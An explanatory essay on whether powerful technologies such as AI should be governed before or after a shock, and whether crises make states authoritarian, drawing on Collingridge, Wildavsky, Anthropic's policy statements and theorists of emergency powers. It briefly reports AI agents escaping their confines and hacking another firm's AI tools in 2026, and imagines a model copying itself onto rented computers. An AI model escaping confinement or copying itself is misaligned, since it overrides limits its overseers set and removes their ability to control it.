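# Governing Powerful Technologies Before or After a Shock, and Whether Crises Make States Authoritarian

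## The two ways of governing and the claim about crises

Governments write some rules for dangerous technologies before anything has gone wrong, and others only after a disaster. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London policy institute Chatham House, recounts how states agreed binding conventions on nuclear safety after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986. Cold War tensions had blocked the conventions until then. By contrast, social scientists in the United States tried to help steer nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, while it was still hard to say what counted as nanotechnology and most of the public knew almost nothing about it. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) reviews that early history and replies to sceptics who cited both facts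 as objections to the effort.

Advocates of acting early often argue that a state that waits for a catastrophe will respond in an authoritarian way, so rules made in calm times protect freedom as well as safety. Much of the material for this argument comes from *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a BBC Future essay by Luke Kemp, a researcher on global catastrophes at the University of Cambridge. Kemp wrote that politicians tend to reach for more power in a crisis, and that an exception can easily become the norm. But the argument combines several claims that need different evidence.

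### Early, late and in between

Anticipatory governance means the institutions, rules and plans that exist for a technology before it has done serious harm. The 2014 article on nanotechnology describes it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Its three parts are foresight about possible futures, engagement with the public, and integration, which in practice means social researchers working alongside the scientists. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has since taken up the term, and its *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* presents a framework that science ministers welcomed in 2024. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) calls anticipatory governance "not merely faster regulation" and stresses steering a technology before investments, working routines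 and dependencies lock it in. But people know least about a technology's effects when it is easiest to steer, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

Reactive governance means the rules and measures a government adopts in response to a harmful event, either during or after it. The term is neutral. Wilkinson and colleagues think that durable international regimes rarely come from foresight alone, and they expect the same of AI. But they add that crises often produce governance "of some kind", and that its quality depends heavily on earlier preparation.

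A shock is a sudden harm, or a narrow escape from one, that puts a government under pressure to respond. Counting only the shocks that led to a response would bias any test of what crises do. In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped their confines and hacked into another firm's library of AI tools, the New York Times reporters Sanger and Volz found "almost no substantive response" in the capital (*As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*).

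Some technologies, called transformative, raise the stakes because they change many parts of economic and political life at once. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and so has an interest in the matter, puts AI in this class. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares it with nuclear weapons, which changed relations between states, and with the industrial revolution, which changed most other parts of life.

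A state of emergency is a formal declaration that temporarily gives the executive (the president, or the prime minister and cabinet) extra powers and suspends some ordinary limits. The emergency constitution is the part of a constitution that sets out who may declare one, for how long and with what powers. Politicians also use the word "emergency" without making a formal declaration. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor without invoking any legal power. The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* draws this distinction in its attack on the speech. Formal declarations can also remain in force after any visible crisis has ended. The United States had 32 national emergencies in force in February 2020, by Kemp's count, and the oldest went back about four decades. Governments can also take large powers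 without a declaration, as Britain did when it passed counter-terrorism acts as ordinary legislation.

Many rules are neither purely early nor purely late. According to Chatham House, American officials had a full draft of the Montreal Protocol amendment that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before the politics allowed it to pass. Chatham House recommends similar "off-the-shelf" agreements for AI. If such an agreement passed after a disaster, it would be anticipatory in its drafting and reactive in its adoption. Governments can also prepare only their response. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends imagining a concrete event, such as an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented computers, and working out who would notice it today, which agency would take charge and what legal powers that agency would need.

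Old emergency laws combine the two ways of governing differently, because they predate the danger that a government later uses them against. In early 2021 a Dutch court ruled against a Covid-19 curfew because the emergency law behind it suited cases such as a breached dyke, according to a BBC report quoted by AIER, an American free-market institute. An appeal court soon overturned the ruling. China has a general Emergency Response Law covering everything from prevention to reconstruction, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats the system around it as a foundation for handling AI disasters. Kevin Frazier points out in the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that legislators wrote many American state emergency statutes with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, yet the definitions often cover any "man-made" event that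 threatens life or property. A governor could already use these statutes against AI.

### Strict rules, coercion and damage to democracy

People who warn of an authoritarian reaction sometimes have quite different things in mind, and the argument cannot be tested until they are apart.

Stricter regulation of an industry is the mildest way a state can tighten control after a crisis. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators began to score the world's most important banks, and those that score above a set threshold must hold more capital and submit to closer supervision. The rule costs banks money, but it takes no power or freedom from voters, judges or newspapers. The same is true of a tough safety law on reactors or AI models, even a hasty and badly written one. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* warned that delay might lead to "knee-jerk regulation", meaning bad law for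 an industry, not the end of free elections.

Coercive measures are restrictions on the public that the state backs with force or penalties, such as curfews. They can be lawful, limited and democratic. Counsel's review of *Emergency State*, the barrister Adam Wagner's book on the pandemic, gives the rate of lockdown fines as about one for every 500 people in England and Wales, one for every 80 in France, and at first one for every 43 in Spain. Harshness varied widely, and one may think the Spanish level excessive, but voters in all these countries kept the power to remove the government that had fined them, and British voters did so in 2024.

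Turkey's response to the failed coup of 2016 damaged democracy itself. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared a state of emergency and ruled by decree. His government jailed more than 40,000 people whom it accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed independent media, according to the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). It then replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one, amid restrictions on political activity and with little public debate, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*.

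An authoritarian response is one that weakens elections, courts, legislatures, the press or the opposition more than the danger requires. People can disagree about what a danger requires. Van Lit and van Ham accept in *The would-be autocrats' toolkit* (2025) that public health may temporarily outweigh some democratic rights, but they add that a measure can harm democracy even when there is a good reason for it. Safety regulation can also become authoritarian, for example if ministers use a power to keep unsafe products off the market against firms that fund the opposition. Amodei wants the American government to be able to block the release of dangerous AI models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, but he also asks for safeguards against political favouritism.

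To measure the damage, many researchers use scores from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg. The project typically asks five experts on each country to rate, year by year, things that can't be learned from reading the law, such as whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice. A statistical model gives more weight to more reliable experts and produces a range of uncertainty for each estimate. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index combines scores for clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, elected officials and the right to vote. Half of the index is a weighted average of these five scores and half is their product (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, *V-Dem Methodology v16*, 2026).

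The product matters because a single grave weakness lowers it sharply. A country with perfect marks on everything except elections, which are wholly fraudulent, would score 0.375 out of 1. The index does not directly count curfew fines or bank rules, so it suits the question of democratic damage fairly well. Autocratization is a measured decline in how democratic a country is, whether sudden or gradual, and van Lit and van Ham count a fall of more than 10 percent in the index as substantial evidence of it. However, the index relies on experts' judgement, and a dramatic declaration of emergency may influence the ratings they give that year.

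### Three versions of the claim

The claim about crises comes in a weak, a middle and a strong version, and writers slide between them easily.

The weak version of the claim is that crises shift power to the executive. In Wilkinson and colleagues' account, authority concentrates for a while, and officials, regulators or technical experts bypass people who could normally block a decision. Evidence for this version would be presidents and ministers settling matters after a shock that parliaments settled before it. Counting declared emergencies is not enough, since executives can gain power without one. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports democracy abroad, found the lack of parliamentary oversight during the pandemic more worrying than the choice between emergency powers and ordinary law. It also described executive dominance as a global trend older than the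 pandemic. This weakens the claim, because the shock may have done little to cause a shift that was already under way. Finding many shocks that shifted no power would weaken it further.

The middle version adds a ratchet effect, in which state powers grow in an emergency and afterwards shrink only part of the way back. Testing this requires measuring those powers at least before the shock, at its height, and some years after the danger has passed. A long-lived American emergency is stronger evidence if it gives presidents a power they regularly use and would otherwise lack than if they renew the declaration out of habit. Evidence against the middle version would include similar countries gaining the same powers without a crisis, or emergency laws lapsing, for instance through a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Kemp, a critic of emergency powers,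 regards many of the Covid-19 measures as an acceleration of trends already under way.

The strong version holds that authoritarian rule is the normal outcome of a catastrophe, which is a claim about frequency. Testing it requires a list of all the catastrophes that struck democracies, including those after which politics went on much as before, and the claim fails if most of those democracies survived. Studies that look only at countries where democracy declined can't provide this test. The Israel Democracy Institute, for example, compared South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all of which had been stable democracies and had then deteriorated. That selection suits a study of how emergencies speed up a decline, but it can't show how often decline follows an emergency. The institute calls the outcome "not inevitable" and notes that many democracies have come through emergencies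 intact. Even if a shock raised the yearly chance of democratic decline from 4% to 7%, which would be alarming, decline would still be the exception.

Testing any version of the claim requires comparing countries that suffered the same shock. If a pandemic or financial crash hits dozens of democracies and only a few decay, the shock alone cannot explain the decay. The laws, leaders and prior condition of those few are more likely to explain the difference.

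It is harder to know what would have happened without the shock, because nobody can observe it. Researchers estimate it from the country's earlier trend or from similar countries that had no shock. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's democracy score falls from 0.80 to 0.70 in the five years after a terrorist attack, while the scores of comparable countries with no attack fall from 0.80 to 0.76. The natural estimate of the attack's effect is the difference between the two falls, 0.06, rather than the full 0.10. This estimate assumes that all the scores would have changed by the same amount without the attack.

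The assumption is shaky, because a government already bent on weakening its opponents may declare emergencies more readily than others. Lührmann and Rooney (2019) allow for this in their title, *When Democracy has a Fever*, which suggests that an emergency may be a symptom of democratic decline as well as a cause of further decline. Van Lit and van Ham go further and deny that crises are immediate causes at all. They argue that changing oil prices in the 1990s did not drive the decline of democracy in Venezuela, but that Hugo Chávez exploited them. Governments also sometimes declare emergencies when there has hardly been a shock, as President Donald Trump did at the Mexican border in February 2019 to obtain money for a wall. A study of declared emergencies is therefore not quite a study of disasters.

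Even if the strong version were true, it would support early action only if early rules made the catastrophe less likely or the response to it milder, and that needs its own evidence. Early rules can also expand state power. An opinion column in The Progressive, *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026), calls on Congress to create, before any crisis begins, the legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system. Frazier, in his Cato Institute essay, starts from the same worry about being unprepared and asks legislators to settle in advance when a governor may claim emergency powers over AI, how far those powers reach and when they end. The column's proposal would give the government a new power, while Frazier's would limit powers it already has.

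## Arguments for acting early and for waiting

Anyone who wants rules for a technology before it does harm has to answer the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge thought this was seldom possible. By the time people know enough to justify a change, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

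Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the damage is plain, but very little about cars is easy to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on a technology, so changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling list further obstacles that he described and later writers tend to skip. Competing firms or countries put all their effort into improving the same design, and experts close to the industry are too optimistic about it. Large projects such as nuclear power stations take so long to build, and cost so much, that mistakes are very expensive to fix.

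Collingridge thought it was hopeless to forecast a technology's effects in its early years. He advised people to make choices that they could correct cheaply, for instance by building many small power plants instead of a few huge ones. Croy objects that flexibility also costs money, and that nobody in 1908 could have estimated the price of monitoring the air for exhaust fumes, so nobody could have known how much flexibility was worth paying for. But Croy also points out that ignorance is a matter of degree, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. This makes the dilemma much less severe, because regulators rarely know nothing at all.

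### Guston's answer

David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, describes anticipatory governance as three activities, which deal with different parts of Collingridge's problem. Foresight addresses the lack of knowledge. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual methods as scanning for early signs of change, analysing trends and writing scenarios of several possible futures, without relying on any one of them. Public engagement brings in people who will live with the technology, before investors and ministries have settled its direction. Integration lets doubts about a design reach the scientists while they are still working on it.

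Foresight and public engagement can both go wrong. Collingridge described how generous forecasts of energy demand led planners to build more power stations, after which consumers used the extra power and the forecasts came true. Foresight can entrench a technology in the same way if officials treat one scenario as the plan. Genus and Stirling report complaints that public consultations stay at the margins while others make the important commitments elsewhere, and that discussion drifts from whether to choose a project to how to carry it out. When Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists on AI policy in 2024, they found that the specialists considered more citizen participation desirable but not very likely.

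Guston concludes in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* that hearing from people whom earlier debates excluded may not be a complete solution, but can push technology in a more humane direction. This claim is about who takes part and how well they think, so it would be hard to show from it that anticipatory governance has prevented a particular disaster. The three activities also don't amount to binding rules, so a country could do all of them well and still have no law in force when a shock came.

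### The case for waiting

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case against anticipation, by which he meant predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, usually from the centre. He preferred resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and to recover from them. He argued that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever become real, so a society that tries to prevent them all spends most of its effort on the wrong ones, whereas money, knowledge and skill kept in reserve will help against whatever does happen. He also thought that people learn to be safe largely through trial and error, so a rule that forbids any trial until someone has proved it safe also stops the learning. Wildavsky did accept anticipation for dangers that people understand well and can predict with confidence.

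Early rules can also lock in mistakes, because rules can become entrenched just as technologies can. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give examples in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that spreads slowly. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" covers both software that decides claims and software that only reads scanned forms. A law that classes decisions only as fully automated or not discourages firms from trying better forms of human oversight in between. Categories like these tend to outlive the knowledge that produced them, because firms organise themselves around the law.

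But governments do sometimes undo early rules. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software, until court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled the restrictions back, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and by 2025 the European Commission was already proposing to loosen the EU's digital rules, which Ojanen and colleagues attribute to geopolitical competition. So the fear that early laws are permanent is exaggerated, although governments can also loosen them for reasons unrelated to new knowledge about the danger.

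### When waiting pays

An example with invented figures makes the disagreement more exact. A regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous. A rule that stops all further harm costs $30 million whenever the regulator adopts it. If the technology is dangerous and there is no rule, it does $20 million of harm in a first period, while few people use it, and $200 million in a second. At the end of the first period, everybody learns whether the technology is dangerous.

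Acting now costs 30 for certain, which is less than the average cost of never acting, 0.2 × (20 + 200) = 44. But waiting, and adopting the rule only if the danger turns out to be real, costs only 0.2 × (20 + 30) = 10 on average, because there is an 80% chance that the rule is never needed. With these costs, acting now is better than waiting only when the chance of danger is above 30 ÷ (20 + 30), or 60%. Early action is even worse if the regulator knows too little to be sure the rule will hit its target. If the rule misses half the time and the regulator has to start again in the second period, acting now costs 30 + 0.2 × 0.5 × (20 + 30) = 35 on average.

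The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the average costs below show.

| What changes | Act now | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the basic case | 30 | 10 |
| Repealing an unneeded early rule recovers half its cost | 18 | 10 |
| Harm in the first period is 300 and nobody can repair it | 30 | 66 |
| The late rule takes effect halfway through the second period | 30 | 30 |
| Nobody has learned anything by the second period | 30 | 34 |

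Irreversible harm reverses the answer most sharply. Acting now becomes better once irreparable harm in the first period exceeds 120, and at 300 it is better even if the chance of danger is only about 9%. If the same damage could be repaired for 20, the basic case would apply again. Slow lawmaking also weakens the case for waiting. If the late rule arrives halfway through the second period, the technology has already done another 100 of harm, so waiting costs 0.2 × (20 + 100 + 30) = 30, the same as acting now. Any further delay makes waiting the worse choice. Entrenchment alone makes acting now better only if it raises the cost of the late rule above 130, more than four times the cost of the early rule.

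The last row of the table matters in practice because waiting is valuable only for what the regulator learns in the meantime. If the first period brings no news, the regulator still pays for the rule and has allowed the early harm for no benefit.

If late action leads to authoritarian responses, waiting carries a further expected loss. Suppose lasting damage to democracy counts as a loss of 500, and a shock has a 10% chance of causing it. The shock happens only if the danger is real, which has a probability of 0.2, so the added expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 500 = 10. This raises the expected loss from waiting to 20, which is still less than the 30 from acting now. But any powers that early rules give a government exist whether or not the danger is real. A 2% chance that the government abuses them and does the same damage would also add 10 to the expected loss from acting now. Anyone who uses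 the authoritarian argument for early action therefore needs to say what powers the early rules would create.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations like these about AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record, or an exact model, for an AI catastrophe. Forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. This is a sound objection to presenting 20% as a measurement, but a weaker one to the comparison itself, which still shows what people on each side have to believe.

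They also distinguish uncertainty that more study can settle from uncertainty that it cannot. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further observations settled the question. Another year of study would not settle the chance of a nuclear war in the next ten years. Waiting to learn therefore makes sense for dangers like the asteroid, but only uses up time for dangers like nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor put the fear of AI systems catastrophically pursuing the wrong goals in the same class as the asteroid, and so they favour research on it over restrictions. Even if they are right, the third row of the table still applies, and researchers have to find the answer before the harm becomes irreparable.

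### Anthropic's argument, in 2024 and in 2026

AI companies use both sides of this argument. In October 2024 Anthropic warned of "knee-jerk regulation" and asked governments to act within eighteen months. It supported the deadline with test results showing that the share of one set of real programming tasks that the best AI system could solve had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. Such rapid progress is a reason to think that the first period will be short, but it is not evidence that late laws are worse than early ones, and Anthropic offered no other evidence for that claim.

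The deadline passed in April 2026. The laws Amodei mentions from those months, in California, New York and Illinois, made AI developers more transparent. They did less than Anthropic had asked for, but were nothing like the panicked law it had feared.

Amodei explained in June 2026 why he had backed only transparency at first. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was clear that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or how to test for it. He cited Collingridge, and also the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated costs and benefits. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, he wrote that a fixed list of requirements for future models could easily direct 95% of the compliance effort to things that hardly matter, while missing some of the biggest risks. The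 95% is an illustration with no measurements behind it, but his account of how such lists fail is useful because Anthropic has written them for itself.

By 2026 he thought the risks were definite enough to justify binding rules. He changed his mind mainly because of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at computer attacks alarmed people responsible for security. He proposed compulsory outside testing of the largest models in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

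In the terms of the example, Amodei's first step was to accept a small loss in exchange for information. If reporting rules add a loss of 2 and ensure that the regulator learns the truth in time, the total loss from waiting is 12, against 34 when nobody learns anything. This is a good argument for transparency, and it does not depend on trusting the company. The evidence he cites came from a model's abilities, before any disaster, so learning does not always require a shock.

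His account has two problems, however. He describes transparency as the approach the company had settled on, but the 2024 statement said transparency alone was not enough, because companies could declare very weak safety practices, and it called for incentives to make those practices effective. He also complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. If that is true, a legislature that waits for clear evidence before starting on binding rules will finish too late, as in the fourth row of the table.

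Anthropic also has money at stake. In 2024 it offered its own safety policy as a prototype for regulation, and a law modelled on what a company already does costs that company little and its rivals more. Large firms can also afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones. However, the 2026 proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own products, which would cost it revenue. Its commercial interest doesn't show that its reasoning is wrong, but it is a reason to check the details of its proposals, such as which models they cover and who does the testing.

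In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose a way to deal with slow lawmaking without writing the main rules early. They want governments to spend now on what regulation will need later: staff who understand AI, access to information from the companies, protection for employees who report dangers, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They argue that this capacity takes a long time to build and would burden companies very little. If spending 3 on it removed the delay in the fourth row, waiting would cost 13 instead of 30. But a government intent on abusing its powers would also want flexible ones, so the limits on those powers would matter as much as their flexibility.

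### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor's position on AI is the closest to Wildavsky's. They define resilience as the capacity of a system to deal with harm, and much of what they propose has to happen before any harm does. Governments would protect the free press, fund research on risks, hire technical experts, set up early warning systems and require companies to report failures. By the definitions used here, this is largely anticipatory governance, but directed at hospitals, power grids and public bodies instead of at controlling AI models. The main dispute is over what they call nonproliferation, meaning rules that keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licences to build it. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, that enforcement would have to become ever harsher as the cost of building AI falls, and that a single leak could defeat the whole system.

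Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. Internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and software companies responded with better updates, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Nobody had to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers could at one point bring down major websites. But people could repair those losses, so the history resembles the basic case in the example. It is much weaker evidence about a danger such as an engineered epidemic, where the first failure might be irreparable.

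In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) present resilience as a complement to controls on AI models, which seems the safer reading of the evidence. They compare resilience to adapting to climate change, and controls to cutting emissions. For a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, they suggest making staff contact details harder to find, training staff to spot the emails, and planting false documents so that stolen files are worth less. Defenders can do all of this without knowing which AI model the criminal used.

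It is harder to judge how much time there is to build resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit the speed of the transformation. They want serious reform of institutions, with resilience at the centre of a broad set of defences. They also announce their new non-profit laboratory for this research, so they too have a stake in the conclusion, though not a commercial one.

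Slow adoption allows time to prepare for only some dangers. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not. When AI agents broke into another firm's systems in 2026, the break-in did not depend on any organisation adopting them. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI like earlier technologies.

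Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments neglect resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, all of which they think the American federal government handles badly. Restricting a few companies by executive order is easier. They warn that policymakers must either invest in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions", meaning measures that restrict people because of anticipated harm, burden those who did not cause it, or bypass the normal process of government. This is close to the claim that late action leads to authoritarian responses, even though Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most early restrictions on AI. They base their warning on how Washington works now and don't offer a case in which neglect led to emergency rule. To show that hasty measures would do lasting damage to democracy, one would also need to explain why rulers gain power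 in a crisis and why they might keep it.

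## Theories of why crises strengthen rulers, and the replies

Most explanations of why rulers gain power in a crisis share five steps. A shock frightens people, and they want protection. The legislature hands power to the executive, which can act faster. Judges, legislators and journalists then check the executive less closely. When the danger has passed, the executive keeps part of the extra power. Any of these steps can fail to happen, and the main theorists disagree about which ones usually occur.

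### Who panics in a disaster

The public is usually calmer than this account suggests. Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, blames disaster films for the idea that people trample their friends and relatives to save themselves. In real disasters, Clarke writes, people may risk their lives to help others. Rebecca Solnit, who wrote a book on how communities behave in disasters, says in an interview excerpted in Schneier's *Elite Panic* that sociologists have been reaching this conclusion since the 1950s. Their research also left them deeply critical of the authorities.

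In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) describe how powerful people may fear a public panic, cause one, or panic themselves. They draw partly on their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and call their argument "evocative, not definitive". They offer a concept and some cases but do not estimate how often officials panic.

Kathleen Tierney, another sociologist of disasters, lists signs of elite panic that include an obsession with looting, a fear of poor people and immigrants, and a willingness to use deadly force, according to Wikipedia's *Elite panic*. The Scholar's Stage's *Scrap the Myth of Panic* offers a reason for such behaviour. People judge leaders by how they handle a disaster, but leaders have less control and know less than usual during one, so they come to distrust the public and withhold information.

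Luke Kemp's "stomp reflex" extends the idea to governments in general. He argues that in an emergency rulers give more power to those at the top of the state and restrict the freedom and influence of citizens, who could otherwise organise much of the response. He thinks this makes disasters worse. China lost crucial days and weeks of the pandemic by suppressing news of the outbreak, while Taiwan acted early because a health official noticed a popular post on an online forum. Kemp also cites a study of natural disasters which found that, after controlling for the size and severity of the disaster, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power.

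That finding may partly reflect other failings of the same governments, and a list of leaders who overreacted doesn't reveal how many did not. Kemp's argument is also narrower than it may sound, since he credits lockdowns with saving millions of lives and thinks governments can impose them democratically.

People can want protection without panicking. Kemp notes that strong majorities supported lockdowns, and he cites research attributing almost half of the fall in transmission to changes people made before the lockdowns began. Surveys and experiments could measure how much more authority people accept when they are afraid. But demand for protection need not give the executive more power if people can see another protection working, such as well-stocked hospitals. Officials can also limit fear by publishing what they know.

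### Who decides that there is an emergency

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, thought that emergencies reveal who really holds power. He opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, meaning a danger so extreme that ordinary law can't deal with it. He argued that no legislature can describe every such danger beforehand or list the measures that will end it. Somebody must therefore decide whether the exception exists and what to do about it, and a constitution can at most name that person. Schmitt concluded that whoever makes this decision stands above the ordinary law, even in a state that claims to divide its powers.

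Schmitt (1926) did distinguish temporary from open-ended dictatorship. He held in *Dictatorship* that while a constitution remains in effect, a dictatorship can only be provisional, however wide the dictator's powers. His example was Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution, which allowed the president to restore order with the army and temporarily suspend certain fundamental rights. A revolutionary party that promises to rule only until the people can express their will freely is different, because the party itself decides when they can.

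Schmitt was right about the limits of legislation, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A constitution can split the decision, so that the cabinet declares an emergency, parliament must renew it every month, and a court can strike down particular measures. His followers might answer that in a real crisis one of these bodies will prevail over the others. Sometimes one does, but governments also lose votes and court cases during emergencies.

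The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), wanted to use concentrated power to save democracy. *Book Reviews and Notices* (Ogden, 1949) quotes his premise that democracies design their complex systems of government for normal, peaceful conditions, and that these systems often can't cope with a great crisis. Rossiter concluded that no government can survive if it rules out dictatorship when the nation's life is at stake.

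The Roman Republic set a precedent for granting one person temporary power. Kemp counts 95 appointments of a dictator over about 300 years. Each was for a specific task and for at most six months, and the Senate kept control of the budget. Dictators rarely abused their power until the Republic's last period.

Rossiter attached eleven conditions to emergency rule. The most important ones bar those who will hold the emergency powers from declaring the emergency or declaring it over. The government must also plan for the end of the emergency at the start, change no right or procedure more than the crisis requires, and restore the old system as fully as possible. These conditions make sense only to someone who both wants more government and distrusts it, a combination that a reviewer in The Spectator found paradoxical (*Crisis Government*, 1948).

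Germany under its 1919 constitution was the hardest case for the theory. Rossiter wrote in *Constitutional Dictatorship* that no constitutional democracy had needed or used emergency government so much. Under Article 48, the president both declared the emergency and held the emergency powers. The encyclopedia article *Crisis Government* warns that long-used emergency arrangements can become tools for destroying the order they are meant to protect. In an introduction to a later edition of Rossiter's book, Quirk doubts that governments still return to normal quickly after a crisis, as the theory assumes. American presidents declare national emergencies themselves and usually decide when to end them, so the dozens still in force would fail Rossiter's test.

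The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that such conditions can't hold and that democracies can mostly do without them. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that only the executive has the information, speed and secrecy that an emergency calls for. Judges and legislators know this, so they defer. Posner and Vermeule think this deference is right, because every government trades some liberty for security, and a judge who knows less than the president is unlikely to make a better trade. In 2008, for example, the Treasury asked Congress for authority to spend up to $700 billion on a financial rescue, and Congress granted it in about two weeks, with amendments. Posner and Vermeule accept that the law restrains presidents only weakly in emergencies, but they rely on politics to restrain them, because presidents need votes and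 need people to believe them.

Political restraint protects some people much better than others. *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (FEE, 1999), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, recounts that the American government confined about 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, in camps without due process during the Second World War. The Supreme Court let the policy stand, and voters re-elected President Franklin Roosevelt in 1944. Most voters had little to lose from an abuse that fell on a small minority. Political restraint also depends on fair elections and a free press, so it fails when a ruler uses an emergency to attack them, as Erdoğan did in Turkey.

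Laur (2024), in *The Aporia of Adjudicating Emergencies in Liberal Democracies*, studies the European Court of Human Rights, the French councils and the United States Supreme Court, and challenges the common view among lawyers that the highest courts are the last barrier against abuse. Rossiter expected little from judges. Lanke (2014), in *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*, quotes his view that only the people's "overt or silent resistance" sets practical limits to abuse. Legislatures can maintain scrutiny by continuing to meet and by making ministers regularly ask for their powers to be renewed.

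### Why powers outlast the danger

Higgs, a libertarian, gave the best-known account of how growth in government persists after a crisis in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He divides a crisis into five stages: normal growth, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a return to normal growth. His graph plots the logarithm of the size of government against time, so a straight line means steady percentage growth. The ratchet effect is the gap between the actual size of government after the crisis and the size it would have reached anyway. Suppose government measures 100 and grows by 2% a year, which would bring it to 122 after ten years. If a war pushes it to 200 and it has fallen back to 140 by the tenth year, the ratchet effect is 18, not the total rise of 40.

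The First World War is Higgs's clearest American example.

| Stage | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|
| Normal growth | In 1914 federal spending was under 2% of national output, and 99% of people owed no income tax |
| Expansion | A law of 1916 let the president take over transport in wartime; after entering the war in 1917 the country introduced a draft and punished obstruction of recruitment under the Espionage Act |
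| Maturity | The government ran the railways and telephones, had more than 5,000 mobilisation agencies and built up forces of four million |
| Retrenchment | The draft ended with the armistice in November 1918, and most economic controls were gone by the end of 1920 |
| Normal growth again | The Espionage Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act stayed in force, and Congress kept much of the federal role in railways and shipping |

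In Reason's *Past Crises Have Ratcheted Up Leviathan. The COVID-19 Pandemic Will Too*, Higgs and a co-author give two reasons why some of the government's growth outlasts a crisis. Officials and businesses that benefit from a programme defend it, often with help from members of Congress, and crises also change people's ideas. After 1918 many influential Americans believed that federal controls had helped to win the war, so Roosevelt's government used them again in the Depression. According to the Independent Institute's *Coronacrisis and Leviathan*, officials copied many of the new agencies' charters almost word for word from wartime ones. In 1933 Roosevelt also used the Trading with the Enemy Act to close the country's banks. A power can therefore go unused for years and still be part of the ratchet.

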